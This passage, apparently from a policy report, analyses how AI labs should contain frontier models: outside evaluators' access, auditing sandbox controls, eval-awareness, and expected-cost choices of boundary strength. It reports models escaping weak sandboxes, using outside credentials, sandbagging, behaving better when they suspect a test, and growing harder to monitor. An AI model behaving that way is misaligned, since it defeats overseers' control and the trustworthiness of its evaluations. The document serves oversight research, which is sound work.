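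The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests a level of access for each of these meanings.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they get | When it might suit |
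|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: "best practice" | Ask questions and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2: "the state of the art" | Also inspect some internal data | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3: "more innovative" | Inspect everything and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Short deadlines can also limit outside evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments of other models have lasted more than 20 business days. Testers with little time have less chance to design new tests or rerun one that failed for technical reasons, so they may miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access creates security risks and takes up staff time, but think that controlled interfaces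 and secure rooms could deal with much of this.

These access levels were designed for measuring capability. Someone with full access to a model's weights might learn how well it can hack without learning whether its test machine is connected to the internet. An auditor of containment needs access to the surrounding network, the logs and the people on call.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

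Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outsiders some of that access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

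METR's reviews earlier in the year depended much more on documents. For its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR had a version with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its March review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions themselves, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Reviewing redactions gives readers some protection against a company that hides bad news as a trade secret, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the company hasn't noticed.

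OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce bring in more organizations, but each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication, which is weaker than a right to block it. A delay could still matter if a finding concerns a barrier that other laboratories also use. It would be better to warn those laboratories privately at once and publish the details after they have fixed the problem.

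METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 on the proposed scale, because it combines non-public information with a view of the whole organization. OpenAI's could reach the same level if the four scopes together cover its test environments, internal deployment and response to alerts. If those subjects fall between the scopes, all four assessors could work carefully and still miss them. The July investigation had this weakness, because the agreement left out the warnings in May and OpenAI's response to them.

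Both companies could presumably present these evaluators as the outside auditors they promised the White House. But the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison have legal powers, and their access doesn't depend on the bank's consent. METR has access by agreement, and a company unhappy with its findings might offer less next time.

### Finding controls that exist only on paper

Two failures at Anthropic are a good test of these arrangements. Filters for contractors were missing and test machines were wrongly connected, but the people responsible believed that both controls were in place. An auditor who read the policy and interviewed them would probably have believed it too.

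California's ban on false statements wouldn't have helped much, because it exempts statements a company makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Whistleblower protection wouldn't have helped either, because nobody knew there was anything to report. The accord's internal team could have found both faults by testing the controls directly. It could have sent a harmless request through a contractor's account to see whether the filter responded, and tried to reach an outside address from the test machine.

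The frequency of such tests also matters. If a sandbox is accidentally online for two weeks, an inspector who visits on one random day a year has about a 4 percent chance of visiting during that time. Monthly checks would catch the fault a little under half the time, and weekly checks would always catch it. An annual inspection would have had about a 92 percent chance of falling within the eleven-month filter lapse, but would have caught it only if the inspector thought to test contractors' accounts. Most checks should therefore be automated, and outsiders should confirm that they run and carry out some unannounced tests of their own choosing.

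OpenAI's failure in June was different because on-call staff saw the warning and let the test continue. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about model security months before the breach, and that executives pushed for faster testing. An outsider with access to staff and incident records could have found these problems, which a technical scan of the sandbox might have missed. SB 53 could also help, because it protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

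European regulators have the strongest formal powers. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. But it sees little of a laboratory's daily work and would usually need a reason to investigate. METR's staff at Anthropic are more likely to notice a discrepancy early, although six people can examine only a small part of the company. They would be more useful if Anthropic let them run unannounced tests on any sandbox and publish how many failed. They could publish that number without revealing how to get out of a sandbox.

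## Choosing a level when capability and intent are uncertain

A laboratory whose controls all work can still choose the wrong level of containment, because it must estimate both what a model could do and whether the model would try. Either estimate can easily be too low. The frameworks and laws of 2026 mostly let the laboratory decide how much to rely on each estimate.

### Why capability estimates tend to be low

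If a model succeeds in a capability test, it clearly has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools, too little time or a badly worded task. When Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems, the teams reported significant operational issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's view that these issues came from the tools and software around the model, and not necessarily from a lack of ability.

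A model might also hold back on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 report from AISI, says that some models could strategically underperform when prompted to. AISI had no evidence at the time that models did so unprompted. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so the finding is only mildly reassuring about current ones.

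Even an accurate assessment of a model goes out of date. METR (2026) assessed an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 for its ability to do AI research, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely, though it was not certain, that the model could fully automate that research. It recorded these observations on September 23 and published them on November 9, and further training or better tools can make a model more capable in seven weeks. In its August risk report, Anthropic also said that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case a steady trend in past scores would give no warning.

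### Why good behavior in a test is weak evidence

Assessing intent has the additional problem that the model may suspect it is being tested. AISI found that in 96 percent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure shows that in nearly every run, the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show whether the model concluded it was in a test or behaved differently, or how often it considers the question during ordinary work. If it does so just as often then, its suspicion is a poor indicator of whether a situation is real.

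Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect of test awareness. The models' internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36 percent of the Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

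It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

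peralice (2026) found a clearer effect in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured and also told the models they were being tested.

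These doubts affect how to read Anthropic's most encouraging result. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

Two newer models scored far below 39 percent, so their behavior in this test has changed. The difference between their rates, 3.1 and 3.3 percent, is too small to rank them. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the test measured whether a model would use an opening, not whether it could get through a good barrier. In a separate test of finding 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent. Mythos 5.2, the newer model, was therefore better at hacking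 but about as willing to leave a weak sandbox.

Nobody has settled why newer Claude models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. They disagreed about the British hacking incident, but either explanation would also fit the sandbox results. If awareness is the main reason, the 3.1 percent could rise when a model is confident it isn't being tested.

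A rate of 3.1 percent also isn't negligible, since it would mean about 310 cases in 10,000 similar scenarios. Monitors can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds.

### Matching the level to measured capability

Under the simplest rule, a laboratory moves a model to stricter containment when tests show that the model has reached a capability threshold. The best argument for this rule is that it ties spending on containment to evidence. The laboratory doesn't slow every project for a danger that may not exist, and an outsider who sees the test results can check whether it acted on them. Without a measured trigger, a laboratory can too easily find reasons to stay at its current level.

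The drawback is that the laboratory acts late. OpenAI's Astra, for example, had critical hacking ability before the company measured it. Tests also seldom settle the matter. Mowshowitz describes decisions about Anthropic's thresholds as "ultimately a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data, sees moderately higher numbers and then makes a judgment. In the scientific exercise, no team's biology report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher biological threshold, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it, and doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

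### Adding a margin and acting on doubt

A more cautious laboratory sets its trigger below the dangerous level and also acts when it can't rule out that a model has reached that level. The argument for this is that a laboratory can relax containment that turns out to be too strict, after losing some time and money, but can't undo a break-in at another company if containment is too weak.

The margin between the trigger and the threshold has to cover both growth between tests and ability that the tests miss. Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points a month and the laboratory tests it every two months. A trigger 10 points below the threshold covers only the growth. If the test also underestimates the model by 8 points, the trigger has to be 18 points below the threshold.

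Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for its misuse filters because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. In early tests of Fable 5.2 two months later, the filters blocked about 55 percent fewer requests, and Anthropic considered them just as robust. These filters protect against users rather than the model, but they show that the drawbacks of a margin can shrink once the laboratory has better tools.

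Choosing stronger containment whenever there is doubt gets harder to sustain as models improve, because at some point a laboratory can't rule out dangerous hacking ability in any new model and the rule puts all of them at the top level. Caution can also delay the tests that would reduce the doubt. AISI, for example, paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations for about two months after its incident. That delay is acceptable for hacking tests, where a mistake harms outsiders.

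### Assuming the worst intent

A laboratory can also assume that the model will attack if it can, and choose the level based on capability alone, without estimating intent. AISI (2026) now takes this position on test environments, which it says must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The laboratory still has to estimate capability, so it can combine this rule with a margin.

The best reason for the rule is that people have misjudged intent even when they saw the relevant behavior. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had no dangerous coherent goals. It had noticed the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but didn't believe this significantly raised the risk. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed later followed much the same pattern. In the British tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, about 21 percent,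 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model can behave like an attacker during a single task without having a hostile long-term plan.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other developers' models showed similar problems.

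The rule's drawbacks are greatest in internal deployment. A laboratory can keep a model under test away from the internet, but a model that writes the company's code needs access to that code. If the laboratory consistently acted on the worst assumption, it could hardly use its most capable models. It would also get no benefit from making a model better behaved.

A reasonable compromise is to let bad results count for more than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. A laboratory could tighten containment after such a result, but keep its tests just as isolated when a model behaves well. Good results could still help it decide how much access to give a model at work, where monitoring provides some protection if the decision is wrong.

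### A worked decision

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A laboratory is about to run a series of tests and can use a weak boundary or a strong one, which costs 20 units more. It estimates a 0.2 chance that the model is capable of a serious attack and a 0.5 chance that a capable model would try one. If a capable model tries, the weak boundary has a 0.3 chance of failing and the strong one has a 0.03 chance. All these chances apply to the whole series of tests.

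The chance of a breach is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 with the weak boundary and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.003 with the strong one, a reduction of 0.027. The strong boundary is worth 20 units if a breach would cost more than about 741 units (20 ÷ 0.027). If the laboratory assumes that the model will certainly try, the reduction doubles to 0.054 and the break-even cost falls to about 370 units.

| What the laboratory assumes | Chance the model is capable | Chance it tries | The strong boundary pays if a breach costs more than |
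|---|---|---|---|
| A failed capability test proves the model can't attack | 0 | 0.5 | It never pays |
| Its best estimates are right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 741 |
| The model will try if it can | 0.2 | 1 | 370 |
| The model is capable, because tests can't rule it out | 1 | 0.5 | 148 |
| The model is capable and will try | 1 | 1 | 74 |

Assuming the worst intent makes only a twofold difference here because the laboratory already thought an attempt quite likely. The difference is much larger for a laboratory that trusts its model. If it put the chance of an attempt at 0.01, it would keep the weak boundary unless a breach would cause a loss of more than about 37,000 units. If the true chance was 0.5, that would be the wrong choice for any loss between 741 and 37,000 units.

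A test of intent can justify a lower estimate of the chance of an attack, but only if the model can't easily recognize the test. Suppose a model that wouldn't attack always passes, and a model that would attack passes 20 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance of an attack falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the break-even cost rises to about 2,222 units. If the model that would attack usually recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 0.47 and raises the break-even cost only to about 782 units.

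The harm from a breach is the hardest quantity to estimate, and a laboratory that counts only its own losses will underestimate it.

The risk of a breach also grows with the number of runs. Suppose each run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a breach (again an invented figure). Over 20,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86 percent. A boundary ten times as reliable would reduce this to about 18 percent. To keep it below 1 percent, the chance per run would have to be about 1 in 2 million, which is too rare for ordinary testing to confirm.

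Twenty thousand runs is a realistic number, since OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. But real runs aren't independent, and a breach becomes more likely if agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did.

### Whether any boundary can hold

Choosing a stronger boundary assumes that one exists, and some people doubt that any boundary will hold against a sufficiently capable model. People design, build and operate every boundary, and a model better than they are at finding mistakes should eventually find one they made. They also can't test the boundary against a model more capable than any they have. Green (2026) considered this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* after OpenAI's second pause, and noted that agents were still getting out.

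Monitoring may weaken as well. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can work out without writing down their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than they had expected.

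The boundaries breached in 2026 were far from the best available, so the breaches don't prove that containment is hopeless. Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July, it left a publicly known flaw unpatched. A laboratory can also remove a connection entirely, which leaves no software on that route for a model to defeat. But a model that anyone uses can't be completely isolated, because people have to read what it produces and may run its code elsewhere.

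Formal verification offers a partial answer. *Containment Verification* treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions from a fixed list. The proof first shows that an abstract design never allows a forbidden effect, whatever sequence of actions the model takes. It then shows that every step the real software takes matches a step in the abstract design. If the design allows connections to only five addresses, the proof covers any request to connect to another, however capable the model is.

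The method has so far worked on PocketFlow, a deliberately small piece of agent software. It requires every outside effect to pass through the verified layer, so it doesn't cover flaws in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware. One such flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, went undisclosed for nearly a decade. The method suits hacking tests particularly poorly, because an agent that can run any code may attack the systems underneath the layer. The proof also doesn't establish whether a permitted message is honest, and the British incident involved deceiving people. *Containment Verification* therefore recommends using an ordinary sandbox as well.

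Alignment is another way to reduce the risk, since a model that never tries to get out doesn't test the boundary. In the worked example, lowering the chance of an attempt from 0.5 to 0.05 would reduce the risk as much as using the strong boundary, and doing both would reduce it a hundredfold. But the laboratory has to know that alignment has succeeded. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that alignment remains unsolved and that developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

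A laboratory can also decide not to train the model. *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026) relays an Axios report that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed keeping unreleased models inside the company, or even pausing training. Keeping a model inside doesn't remove the risk, because staff would still use it and it could still attack the company's own systems. Not training the model avoids that risk, but the laboratory gives up whatever good the model would have done, and a less careful competitor may train a similar one.

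The example also helps show that choosing a boundary is separate from deciding whether to run the model. Suppose a later model defeats the weak boundary with a chance of 0.9 and the strong one with a chance of 0.3. The case for the strong boundary is now even better, since it is worth using if a breach would cause a loss of more than about 333 units. Yet even with the strong boundary, the overall chance of a breach is 0.03, the same as for the earlier model with the weak boundary. If the laboratory considered that too high for the earlier model, it shouldn't run the later one merely because it is using the best boundary available.
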